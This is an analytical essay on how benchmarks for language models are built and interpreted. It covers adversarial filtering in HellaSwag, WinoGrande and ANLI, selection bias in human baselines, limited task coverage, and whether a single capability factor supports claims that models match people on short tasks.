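A model C that also gets 90% of the pool right, but whose errors are unrelated to A's, scores 90% on the published test and seems 60 points better than B. Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial filtering partly because it rewards models in this way for being different without being better. They suggest that a developer could exploit this by training a new model on none of the text the filter model learned from, so that the two models' odd mistakes don't coincide.

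The example overstates human performance by assuming that people's errors are unrelated to A's. If people miss 200 of the 1,000 published items rather than 50, they score 80% and lead B by 50 points. Filtering also concentrates items with wrong answer keys. If 100 items in the pool have a wrong key, A will fail nearly all of them, so their share rises from 1% of the pool to almost 10% of the test. Designers who filter against a model therefore usually ask people to check the items.

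### Filtering by algorithm

*SWAG* (2018), a test about what happens next in a video, introduced adversarial filtering of machine-written answers. The algorithm replaced wrong endings that simple models could spot by their style, and those models' accuracy fell from 60% to near chance. People scored 88%. Google then released BERT, a stronger model, which soon scored over 86%.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, traced this failure to the program that had written SWAG's wrong endings. Its prose was so unlike a person's that when they used BERT as the filter, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however many endings they replaced. They built HellaSwag with a better writer and a better filter:

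1. Collect short texts with their real endings, from video captions and how-to articles.
2. Have a language model, OpenAI's first GPT, write many wrong endings for each text.
3. Split the items at random into two parts, and train BERT on one part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. Run BERT on the other part, and replace the wrong endings it easily spots with others from the supply.
5. Reset BERT, split the items again and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.
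6. Show people each text with the real ending and five generated ones, and replace any generated ending they find realistic.

The last step, agreement filtering by human checkers, changed the scores on the video items a great deal. Before it, people got only 60% of these items right, because the algorithm had selected many wrong endings that could plausibly be correct. BERT scored 25.5%, about what guessing would give. On the published video items, people scored 94% and BERT about 52%, so the filtering doubled BERT's score but still widened people's lead from 34 points to 42. The how-to items had been easy for people from the start, and filtering raised the human score only from 93.5% to 96.5% and BERT's from 41% to 45%.

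WinoGrande's algorithm, AFLite, removes whole questions instead of rewriting their answers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, began with 77,000 pronoun questions from crowdworkers. Three other workers checked each question and passed 53,000 of them, after which the filtering went as follows:

1. Train the model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those. Use RoBERTa to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers.
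2. Choose 10,000 questions at random, and train a very simple classifier to predict the answer from the numbers alone. Test it on the rest. Do this 64 times.
3. Give each question a score, the share of these classifiers that got it right.
4. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as each scores at least 75%.
5. Start again from step 2, and stop once fewer than 500 questions qualify.

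The algorithm left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of those that entered it. People scored 94.0% on the result, and the best model 79.1%.

Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to remove giveaways rather than easy questions, but the two are hard to separate. In one pair of sentences they removed, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak. The other sentence is the same except that "he" was very strong. The researchers count this as a giveaway because the negative word goes with the person described negatively. But a person would also connect weakness with beginner walls, and much ordinary writing is consistent in this way. Bowman and Dahl warn that this kind of filtering can stop a test from measuring skills that the task requires but the filter model already has.

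The workers had written WinoGrande's questions in pairs modelled on Winograd's, and AFLite broke up many pairs by removing only one of the two sentences. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions have no partner. Kocijan and colleagues put the share at slightly more than half and add that many questions no longer meet the rules for a Winograd schema. In the original Winograd test, the pairs were the main protection against clues that give away the answer.

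### Three rounds of fooling a model

For ANLI, people searched for the model's mistakes by hand. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a passage and a label, such as "definitely incorrect", and asked them to write a statement that fitted the label but that a model would misjudge. The workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and kept trying until they fooled it or ran out of tries (5 in the first round, 10 in later rounds). Two other people then labelled each statement that had fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. Only failures that at least two checkers confirmed went into the test.

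After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and started again. The third round added news, fiction, speech and how-to articles to the Wikipedia passages used in the first two.

| Round | Model to fool | Model disagreed with the writer | Checkers confirmed the error | Model's score on that round's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% of examples | 18.3% | 0% |
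| 2 | RoBERTa, trained on round 1 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 19.3% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 20.4% |

The scores in the second and third rounds are above zero because the researchers used several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each attempt. All three rounds' scores are far below the 33% that guessing would give.

The third-round model's results depended heavily on the choice of items. It scored about 91% on MultiNLI, an entailment test that nobody had filtered against it. When people wrote examples to fool it, fewer than one in eleven produced a confirmed error. On a test made up of those errors, it scored 20%. All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the last might conclude that the model can't do the task.

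On ANLI, the checkers confirmed only about half of the model's apparent errors. People score high on the published items partly because the researchers left out the examples that didn't convince the checkers.

Later models have caught up on these three tests at very different speeds (all figures are percentages):

| Test | People | Best model at release | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95.6 | 47.3 | 92 (Qwen 2.5 32B) |
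| WinoGrande | 94.0 | 79.1 | 87.5 (GPT-4), 91.2 (UNICORN, fine-tuned) |
| ANLI, round 3 | At least two checkers agreed on each item | 48.3 | Under 70 (best base models of 2024) |

GPT-4's score comes from *WinoWhat* (2025), a study of WinoGrande. The ANLI figure comes from *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), which tested Llama and Mistral models trained only to predict text, so the assistants built on them may have done better. All the later scores date from 2025 or before, and 2026 models may well score higher.

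The natural language processing researcher who commented on Finnveden's post pointed out that ANLI was not a true adversarial test of GPT-3, even though GPT-3 scored low on it. People had searched for mistakes by BERT and RoBERTa, not GPT-3. He thought that if they had searched for GPT-3's mistakes, the small improvement Finnveden saw in the largest model might have disappeared.

### Whether adversarial tests are fair

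An adversarial test is fair if it is harder for every model by about the same amount, whichever model did the filtering. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, checked this with 18 models and four tests that nobody had filtered against a model. They used each model in turn as the filter, with a version of AFLite, and then measured how all 18 did on the remaining items.

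Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models got 80% to 90% of the full MultiNLI set right, but after the strongest model had filtered it, none got more than 45%. The models' ranking also changed from filter to filter. Some of this is noise, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

Chance is less likely to explain why the filter models themselves fell in the rankings. When Phang and colleagues ranked a model on items it had filtered itself, it almost always fell, usually by several places, and never rose. They found the same pattern in ANLI, where RoBERTa scored markedly below chance on the second and third rounds while most other models scored near chance. HellaSwag is a partial exception. BERT had filtered its items but still scored highest at release, presumably because the other models were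 much weaker to begin with.

The filters also kept the items that people dispute. In two of the tests, five people had labelled each item, and the stronger the filter, the less those people had agreed about the items that remained. Madaan and colleagues read 40 items on which Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tested, disagreed with MultiNLI's answer key, and found some room for interpretation in every one. On one of them, 31 of 100 people agreed with the model. This suggests that a good model's remaining errors on an ordinary test are largely disputed items, so a filter that keeps the model's errors will also keep disputed items. Adversarial filtering may therefore measure less and less as models improve, unless people check the selected items.

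Phang and colleagues accept adversarial tests but advise designers to try them on a wide range of models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the performance of the model used to filter it. They didn't include models like GPT-3, so the size of these effects on current models is uncertain.

Kwa and colleagues see the same problem in comparisons with people. They say designers often bias the comparison by choosing items that are hard for current models relative to humans. They name HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, as tests filtered against the best models of their time. When such a test is released, a model's low score on it is weak evidence about how the model would have done on all the questions the designers considered.

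METR tried to avoid this bias in its shortest tasks, which its staff wrote before seeing how any model did on them. Its longer tasks are less protected from it. In January 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that, like most benchmark developers, METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. They try to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but he accepts that selection bias is possible.

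### Removing what people get wrong

When people check a test and remove bad items, both scores normally rise, but the gap between them can widen or narrow. On the invented test, the model scores 91% and people score 89%. Suppose checkers delete 100 of the 1,000 items as ambiguous or too hard. People had answered 40 of those correctly and the model 60, because it was better at guessing the majority's reading. Each now has 850 right out of 900, or 94.4%, so the model has lost its lead. If the model had also answered only 40 of the deleted items correctly, it would now score 96.7% and its lead would have grown slightly. In both cases the scores move closer to 100%, which a reader might take as a sign that the task is nearly solved.

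Some of the deleted items may be hard rather than faulty. If two of three checkers misread a hard sentence that has one correct reading, agreement filtering removes it along with the faulty ones. The test then no longer measures how a model handles sentences that most people get wrong, and a model needs less skill to reach the ceiling.

The human score can be too high if the same people's answers are used both to choose the items and to set the baseline. Suppose every expert has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. Two experts try 1,000 questions, and the designers keep the 640 that both got right. These two experts score 100% on the published test, while a new expert of the same ability would score about 80%.

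A milder form of this probably happened with GPQA Diamond. Specialists in the field answered each GPQA science question, as did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. The Diamond set consists of 198 questions that the specialists generally got right and most of the others got wrong. Specialists scored about 65% on the full set and 81% on Diamond, while the others fell from 34% to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. OpenAI later recruited experts who had played no part in choosing the questions, and they scored 69.7%. Selection may not explain the whole gap between the two expert groups, because they were different people. But a model that scores 75% beats only the later group, which is the safer comparison.

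SWE-bench Verified shows how much cleaning up a benchmark can raise a model's score. In the original SWE-bench, a model tries to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automatic tests check the result. In 2024 OpenAI paid developers to screen the problems and kept 500, leaving out those with vague descriptions or with tests that might reject a good fix. GPT-4o's best score roughly doubled, from 16% to 33%, without any change to the model. The old score understated GPT-4o's ability because some tests rejected correct fixes. But programmers do get vague bug reports and have to find out what the sender meant, and the cleaned set contains much less of that work.

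The screening also missed many faults. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. Deleting those problems would raise the scores again, this time mainly by removing ones that the best models get wrong.

### Whether benchmarks are harder than ordinary language

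If a test contains only the hardest part of a pool, its score understates how a model does on the pool as a whole. Suppose a model gets 90% on the hardest tenth and 99.9% on the rest. Its overall score is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 99.9% = 98.9%.

This is very close to Finnveden's guess that 90% on most benchmarks corresponds to at least 99% in ordinary use. For example, he noted that a pronoun in a randomly chosen sentence is easier to interpret than one in a Winograd schema, because the schema's author chose the sentence for its ambiguity.

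WinoGrande allows a rough check because the sizes of the kept and discarded parts are known. GPT-4 got 87.5% of the kept quarter right. If it also got 99.9% of the discarded three quarters right, it would score about 97% on the whole pool. Crowdworkers wrote that pool to be tricky for machines, so resolving ordinary pronouns should be easier, and 99% on those seems plausible.

However, the calculation relies on 99.9% accuracy on the easy part, which a filtered test can't measure. If the model in the first example got 97% on that part instead, it would get 96.3% overall and make more than three times as many errors. Models don't necessarily master easy items before hard ones. In three of their four tests, Phang and colleagues saw the weakest models do slightly better as the filter got stronger, possibly because strong filters remove items that strong models get right and weak models get wrong.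 After removing the faulty questions from Winograd's pronoun questions, Vendrow and colleagues found that the average model still missed about 8% of the rest, even though nobody had selected them for being hard for models.

The researcher denied that benchmarks are harder than ordinary language, arguing that designers want moderately difficult tests on which models can make steady progress. He thought adversarial filtering was too recent, and its effects too variable, to have greatly changed how hard benchmarks are. He also thought ordinary conversation was much harder than SuperGLUE.

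Finnveden had in mind the narrower task of answering simple questions about sentences from people's conversations, such as what a pronoun refers to, whether the speaker is happy or whether they are asking for a cheeseburger. He also believed many assistant tasks break down into questions no harder than those in the benchmarks. The researcher disagreed, because in his experience the last 10% of building a usable system takes knowledge of the business and a lot of software design.

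Finnveden's view seems right for single questions about single sentences in tests like WinoGrande, where the designers removed three quarters of the questions because an algorithm could predict their answers. It has less support for a test like BoolQ, whose questions come from real searches. It is also hard to apply to HellaSwag, where the algorithm changed the incorrect answer choices, so there are no easier natural questions to add back. A model that answers 99% of simple questions correctly may still hold a poor conversation, which was the researcher's point.

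### How tests replace one another

Designers also select whole tasks. When SuperGLUE's designers invited researchers to submit tasks in 2019, they had to leave out the large majority, according to Bowman and Dahl, because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers on them. On the eight tasks that remained, people led BERT by about 18 points. If researchers had submitted 40 tasks and BERT had matched people on the other 32, the average gap across all 40 would have been 3.6 points. By early 2021, models had more or less saturated the remaining eight tasks too.

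Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this as a loss of measuring power. In their model, the amount an item contributes to telling the best systems apart is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best systems and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or their training data have been exposed to it. The function φ is largest when θ equals c, so an item is most useful when it is about as hard as the best systems can manage. As c rises, easy items stop helping, and designers need harder ones, which Esposito and Zhang assume become ever more expensive because few experts can write them.

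This explains why designers discard easy items when they want to rank models against each other, but a claim of parity with people needs different evidence. An item that every good model and every person gets right is useless for ranking, yet it is one more short task on which models match people. A series of tests that keeps only the items useful for ranking will always show models doing poorly, even if they do poorly on fewer tasks every year.

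BIG-bench (2022) collected more than 200 tasks from hundreds of researchers. Later that year, BIG-Bench Hard kept only the 23 on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. Prompted to reason step by step, the model Codex then scored 73.9% on these tasks, against 67.7% for the average rater. For BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025), Google DeepMind replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one and kept revising them until two reference models scored below 70%. The best model at release got about 45%, on an average that heavily penalises low scores on individual tasks. Someone who followed only the newest test would have seen the best score fall by almost 30 points in just over two years, even though models were improving rapidly.

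Other designers choose questions that people answer easily but models often get wrong. SimpleBench (2024) has about 200 multiple-choice questions on everyday matters such as where objects end up or how people behave, often with distracting details. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and the best model at launch got about 42%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 76%. Tests like this are good evidence against human equivalence, because one clear set of easy questions that models fail refutes the claim that they match people on every short task. These tests don't measure how common such questions are, because the designers deliberately selected them.

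### A sample that stays the same

Finnveden had warned that this process might leave only narrow tests whose questions rarely come up in practice, and he suspected that enough further rounds of ANLI would have this result. One item from the third round already shows signs of this. A goose runs onto a rugby pitch, the crowd chants its name, and the test-taker has to decide whether the crowd believed it knew the goose's name. The correct answer is yes, but the model answered that the passage left the matter open.

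Researchers could avoid the problem by drawing items at random from some real use of language, before any model had tried them, and keeping every valid item, however easy it became. The score could then rise only if models improved or had seen the items, and designers could not lower it by changing the questions.

Good sources of test items are hard to find. Bowman and Dahl point out that reading tests and entailment tests need pairs of texts that seldom occur together naturally. Real search queries are plentiful, but they reflect what people think a search engine can answer. Deleting words from ordinary text and asking a model to restore them mostly tests factual knowledge.

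An unfiltered sample also has to be large, because most of its items will be easy. If people get 99.5% of items right and a model gets 98.9%, researchers need nearly 1,800 answers from each before the difference reaches two standard errors, even though the model makes more than twice as many mistakes.

Designers can test hard items more heavily and still estimate a model's score on the full pool by weighting the results. In the example with 10,000 items, they could publish the 1,000 items that model A failed along with 1,000 drawn at random from the other 9,000, and weight the two parts by one tenth and nine tenths. Model B should score about 30% on the first part and 96.7% on the second, which combine to 90%, its true score on the pool. Sakaguchi and colleagues released 31,000 of the questions that their algorithm had removed, but as extra training material, so those questions can no longer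 serve as a clean test.

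## From tested tasks to untested ones

Weighting hard and easy items correctly recovers a model's score on the pool of tasks that the designers collected, but gives no information about tasks outside it. Existing tests have low coverage, meaning that they represent only a small part of the enormous variety of things people do in a minute or two, mostly the tasks that are easy to write down and score. A claim that a model matches people on short tasks in general therefore requires extrapolating from the tested tasks to the untested ones.

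### Twenty tasks drawn at random

In the ideal case, somebody has a complete list of short tasks, draws 20 at random, tests a model and people on each, and finds parity every time. If the model matches people on a share q of the whole list, the chance of 20 successes in 20 draws is q²⁰. That chance is 5% when

q = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86.

If the model matches people on all 20 tested tasks, we can say with 95% confidence that it matches them on at least 86% of the list, because with any lower share a perfect result would happen less than one time in twenty. If the model falls short on one of the 20, the bound drops to 78%. The length of the list hardly matters, just as a poll of 1,000 voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

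| Independent random tasks, all at parity | 5 | 8 | 11 | 20 | 59 | 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks at parity, with 95% confidence | at least 55% | 69% | 76% | 86% | 95% | 99% |

Finnveden used eleven categories. Even if he had drawn them at random and models had matched people in all of them, people could still have been better at nearly a quarter of short tasks.

A bound of 86% also gives limited assurance that a model can automate a whole job. If a job consists of ten tasks picked at random from such a list, the chance that the model matches people on all ten is only about 22%. The bound also gives every task equal weight, however often people do it.

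Similar tests provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose the 20 tasks form five groups of four, and the tests in a group always have the same result. The 20 results then amount to five independent observations, and the bound is 55%. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the usual rule for clustered samples gives 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8 effective tasks and a bound of about 69%.

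A biased sample is a bigger problem. Suppose the list has 1,000 short tasks, of which 200 are easy to turn into tests. The model matches people on 95% of those 200 and on half of the other 800, for a total of 590 tasks, or 59%. If researchers draw all 20 of their tasks from the easily tested 200, they have about one chance in three of finding that the model matches people on every one. They would then calculate a lower bound of 86%, far above the true 59%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because even testing all 200 would only show the model's 95% rate on those tasks.

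### How designers choose tasks

Benchmark designers don't pick tasks at random from a list of short tasks. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) examined benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general ability, including GLUE and SuperGLUE, and called the tasks in them "samples of convenience".

GLUE's designers started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues. They dropped tasks that had licensing problems, complicated formats, or too little room for models to improve. Of the main tasks that remained, two are about single sentences, two about similarity or paraphrase, and four about entailment. Each task makes sense separately, but nobody derived the set from a theory of language understanding. All the tasks are in English, and Raji and colleagues find no tests of pragmatics, which concerns what speakers mean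 beyond their literal words.

SuperGLUE has four question-answering tasks, two entailment tasks, one task on word senses and one on pronouns. If tasks of the same kind always gave the same result, these eight would count as four, and the bound would be 47% instead of 69%. Both figures assume that the tasks were drawn at random, which they were not. Yet when DeBERTa passed the human average on SuperGLUE, Microsoft called it an important milestone toward general AI.

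SuperGLUE's format also limits which tasks it can cover. The natural language processing researcher who commented on Finnveden's post pointed out that every SuperGLUE task had to be a simple choice among labels, so that one program could run them all. A customer service worker has to look things up and take actions in a complicated computer system, often after asking the customer what they meant. This involves vastly more possible sequences of actions than there are labels in a SuperGLUE task. Finnveden thought connecting a model to such systems might be annoying engineering work but would take less than a year once a model could handle the ambiguities of language.

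Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general ability, and that adding more tasks would not help. Their objection is stronger when applied to the list from which tasks are drawn than to the size of the benchmark. Nobody can say what a complete list of language tasks would contain, whereas an employer could write down most of what a particular clerk does. Finite size isn't the real obstacle, because 299 tasks drawn at random from a complete list would be enough for a bound of 99%.

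A later review found similar habits across the field. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 specialists examine 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. They wanted to assess construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. They found that:

- 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for at least some items, and 7.0% used nothing else
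- 12.3% took items only from whatever data was easy to get, and others did so in part
- 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, which makes tests less independent of each other
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that answers a given question
- 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline.

Even the random samples are narrower than the ideal case requires. If a designer picks informal sentences at random from scientific papers to test whether a model can rewrite them in academic prose, the sample fairly represents that task but not other kinds of writing. Two thirds of the benchmarks also have no human baseline, so claims of parity rest on the remaining third, which is another convenience sample.

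Bean and colleagues give an example of how reusing existing material distorts a test. The AIME mathematics competition doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on these problems does not predict how it handles larger numbers. The percentages in their review are rough, because when two reviewers judged the same paper, their agreement averaged only about halfway between chance and perfect.

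### The work that benchmarks leave out

O*NET, a United States government database, is the nearest thing to a complete list of what people do in their jobs. It groups work into 41 broad activities. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns 452 public benchmarks to these activities. It finds at least one benchmark for 24 of them and none for the other 17, which are physical or managerial.

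Some of the 24 have very thin coverage. Only two benchmarks fall under developing objectives and strategies, and one of those is the bar exam. Assisting and caring for others has 21, but nine are versions or offshoots of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and another five belong to the MMMU family, which adds pictures or video to the questions. These tests cover little of what a nurse or carer does in a working day.

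In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) similarly mapped 43 agent benchmarks, in which a model acts step by step in a browser, a program or some other environment. They had a language model match examples to O*NET's categories and checked a sample by hand, with about 90% agreement. Many of the benchmarks' tasks take people longer than a few minutes, so the results bear only indirectly on short tasks.

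Most of the examples involve computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. Other fields get little attention even though people do most of their work on computers:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Most jobs involve dealing with other people, but benchmarks hardly test this. A benchmark can have many tasks and still leave such gaps. WebShop, a simulated online shop, has over 12,000 tasks but covers only 8.7% of the job fields, while GDPval, a set of professional assignments, covers 47.8% with 220 tasks.

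Coverage also depends on what counts as covered. Wang and colleagues find that agent benchmarks cover 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%), compared with 24 in the other study. The two studies used different benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues also count an activity as covered if a single example involves it, even in a digital version of something people usually do with their hands. One example is far too little to estimate how well a model does that kind of work.

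Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to researchers' preference for convenient tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Developers can also train models more easily on tasks with checkable answers, so models are probably better at the tested tasks than at the rest, and their scores likely overstate their performance across all tasks. The invented list, with parity on 95% of convenient tasks and half of the others, exaggerates this likely bias.

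### Other senses and more important tasks

Finnveden considered a crude correction for the fact that the benchmarks test only language. If a fraction f of the human brain handles language, a model that could do every short task might need 1/f times as many parameters as one that could do only language tasks, or five times as many if f is one fifth. He doubted this was fair. He would rather have compared the part of the brain that handles language with the parts that handle planning, learning how to learn and scientific insight, but he had no idea which was larger.

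In a discussion of Cotra's forecast, one reader used Finnveden's graphs to argue that a much larger GPT could help transform the economy sooner than she expected. Another replied that the tasks in the graphs were particularly easy and not that important, so even superhuman performance on them would not transform the world.

The first reader accepted that the tasks themselves would change little, but thought that doing well on them was evidence of general intelligence. If a model trained only to predict text became very good at all of them, he thought there was about a 25% chance that it had developed general intelligence in the relevant sense. His critic put the chance at 10% or 20%, so they disagreed less than it had seemed.

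Finnveden's own, more modest defence was that success on any task is some evidence that a model can do another, and that benchmarks are tasks on which people happen to record progress. This argument depends on success on different tasks being correlated, which researchers can check, and doesn't require benchmarks to be a random sample of tasks.

### Why scores rise together

Psychologists use the term "construct" for an ability that nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their classic tests to benchmarks. The first is convergent validity. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others. The second is discriminant validity, which means that scores on these benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something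 else.

A common-factor model takes the first idea as far as it will go and explains scores on every benchmark by a single ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one at the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Its formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is the same curve as in METR's formula. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Each model has one value of C for every benchmark, and each benchmark has one D and one α for every model. The researchers chose the values that came closest to 1,324 published scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

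The scale is fixed by giving WinoGrande, the pronoun test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's capability is 1.60, so its predicted WinoGrande score is σ(1.60), or about 83%. *WinoWhat* reports 87.5%. GPT-5's capability is 2.65, which gives 93%. The basic formula ignores guessing, so it predicts a score of 50% on WinoGrande for a model with zero capability, the same as random guessing.

The formula, which uses one capability number per model, explains on average 81% of the variance in models' scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Capability also predicts METR's time horizons. A straight line relating it to the logarithm of the horizon explains 85% of the variance. A line based on GPQA Diamond alone explains 75%, and the median for single benchmarks, among the 18 with enough data, is 62%, so combining benchmarks usually works better than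 relying on one.

The errors are still large relative to the differences that determine whether a model matches people. If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, explaining 81% of the variance leaves a typical error of 20 × √0.19, or about 9 points, compared with the invented model's 2-point lead over people.

Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham, who found that two factors explain most of the variance. The first is roughly general capability. He called the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a common profile among Claude models.

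A strong common factor can appear even when no single skill underlies all the scores. Shoe size and reading ability rise together among children between 5 and 15 because both depend on age. The 179 models range from weak early ones to GPT-5, and developers improved many things at once by using more computation and better data. Scores on pronoun and chemistry questions could therefore rise together even if the two had no skill in common. Among models of similar overall strength, one score may be a much weaker predictor of another.

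A factor this general also makes discriminant validity harder to establish. If scores on nearly all tests are strongly correlated, a high score on a pronoun test is good evidence that the model is strong overall but weaker evidence of skill with pronouns in particular.

### Predicting success on a new task

The 1,324 scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and the formula can estimate the rest. It can't predict scores on a task that no model has tried, because it needs models' scores on a task to estimate that task's difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their 38 benchmarks don't come close to covering the full range of economically useful tasks and probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A common factor among these benchmarks may be weaker among the tasks they leave out.

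*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) offers a way to estimate difficulty in advance. It uses 18 scales, each for a different kind of demand that a task can make. A language model rates every item on each scale, following written instructions that people can also apply, and a separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers then train a predictor on a model's results on the rated items to estimate its success on new ones, including items from tasks and benchmarks on which the model has not been tested. They report high predictive power.

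This suits the inference better than a single capability score. Two tasks can be equally hard for a typical model, one because it takes obscure knowledge and the other because it takes a long chain of reasoning. The predictions for a model that is strong only on knowledge would differ between the two. The ratings also don't depend on which models or people took the test, so in principle researchers could use them for both. But the predictor learns from existing benchmarks. If customer service requires something that none of the 18 scales measures, such as noticing that a polite caller is about to cancel, the ratings will leave it out.

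### People on the models' scale

If one ability really lay behind all these scores, it should be possible to place people on the same scale as models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried this in 2026. It added groups of people to Ho and colleagues' data as though they were models, using published human scores. On 30 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly technical and scientific ones, the groups came out in the expected order:

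| Group | Capability | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performers | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

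On this scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro equals the experts, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scores 2.81, between the experts and the committees. The researchers conclude that the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. A reader objected under their post that people in all three groups are still employable. The researchers replied that the result concerns accuracy on closed-ended technical tests and does not mean a model can replace anyone.

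The order depended on leaving out eight benchmarks. When the researchers included all 38, average people ranked above the generalists and the experts. The eight are easy for people but have historically been hard for models. Seven of them have published human scores: HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, OpenBookQA, SimpleBench, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and a test of visual physics.

### Why average people outranked experts

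The groups mostly took different tests. In the table, average people and skilled generalists have no test in common, so the formula can compare them only through the difficulties it derived from models' scores. Experts and average people share only MMLU, where the experts' estimated score is 55 points higher. Including the excluded tests added several high scores for average people on material where models did poorly, but no new scores for experts.

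Two invented tests, both with a slope of 1, show how this reverses the order. Everyday puzzles have a difficulty of 3, because models struggle with them, and science questions have a difficulty of 2. Average people take only the puzzles and get 85%. A model would need a capability of 3 + ln(0.85/0.15), or about 4.7, to get the same score. Experts take only the science test and get 75%, which corresponds to 2 + ln(0.75/0.25), or about 3.1. Average people now seem far more capable than experts, although the two groups never took the same test.

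If average people also took the science test and got 30%, that score alone would put their capability at about 1.2. The formula allows each group only one value, so that value would fall somewhere between 1.2 and 4.7 and predict both scores badly. Missing data causes part of the reversal, but the rest would remain with complete data.

A majority vote of ordinary people gets 94% on WinoGrande, which on Ho and colleagues' scale requires a capability of about 2.75, slightly above GPT-5's. The formula predicts 63% for a group with a capability of 0.55. The comparison is approximate, because a vote scores higher than a single person and the two studies' scales differ a little, but neither difference is likely to explain the 31-point gap.

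Tasks rank differently in difficulty for people than for models. A person who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly say what happens to a glass that falls off a table. Employers rely on this kind of connection when they hire people based on an exam. For a model, passing the harder exam is much weaker evidence that it can do the easier task. Designers also chose or filtered several of the excluded tests to be hard for models, which widens the difference between the two rankings.

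The researchers tried to correct the ranking by filling in missing human scores with their own estimates. This moved most expert groups back above average people, but the estimate of average people's capability was still too high. The researchers attribute this to the remaining gaps in the data, especially the lack of average people's scores on hard tests. They also acknowledge that using a single scale is a serious limitation, and are working on a version with several scales.

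Removing the eight benchmarks was a reasonable way to get a readable scale, but it weakens the result as evidence of parity. The researchers kept the tests on which human and model difficulty agreed fairly well, so the sensible order of the groups doesn't independently confirm that one scale fits both. They also removed many of the short tasks that the inference is about, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA, which were among the benchmarks behind Finnveden's graphs. Models passed average people on the technical tests in late 2022, yet Gemini 3 Pro still trailed people on SimpleBench three years later. Newer models may have closed that gap, but that wouldn't change how long it lasted.

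### How far the common factor reaches

In some fields, tasks that take people more effort are also harder for models. Liu and colleagues found a close link between the two on METR's software tasks. But those tasks range from seconds to many hours, and the relationship can be strong across that whole range yet almost absent among tasks of one to five minutes. Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a dull task that nobody gets wrong may take an hour.

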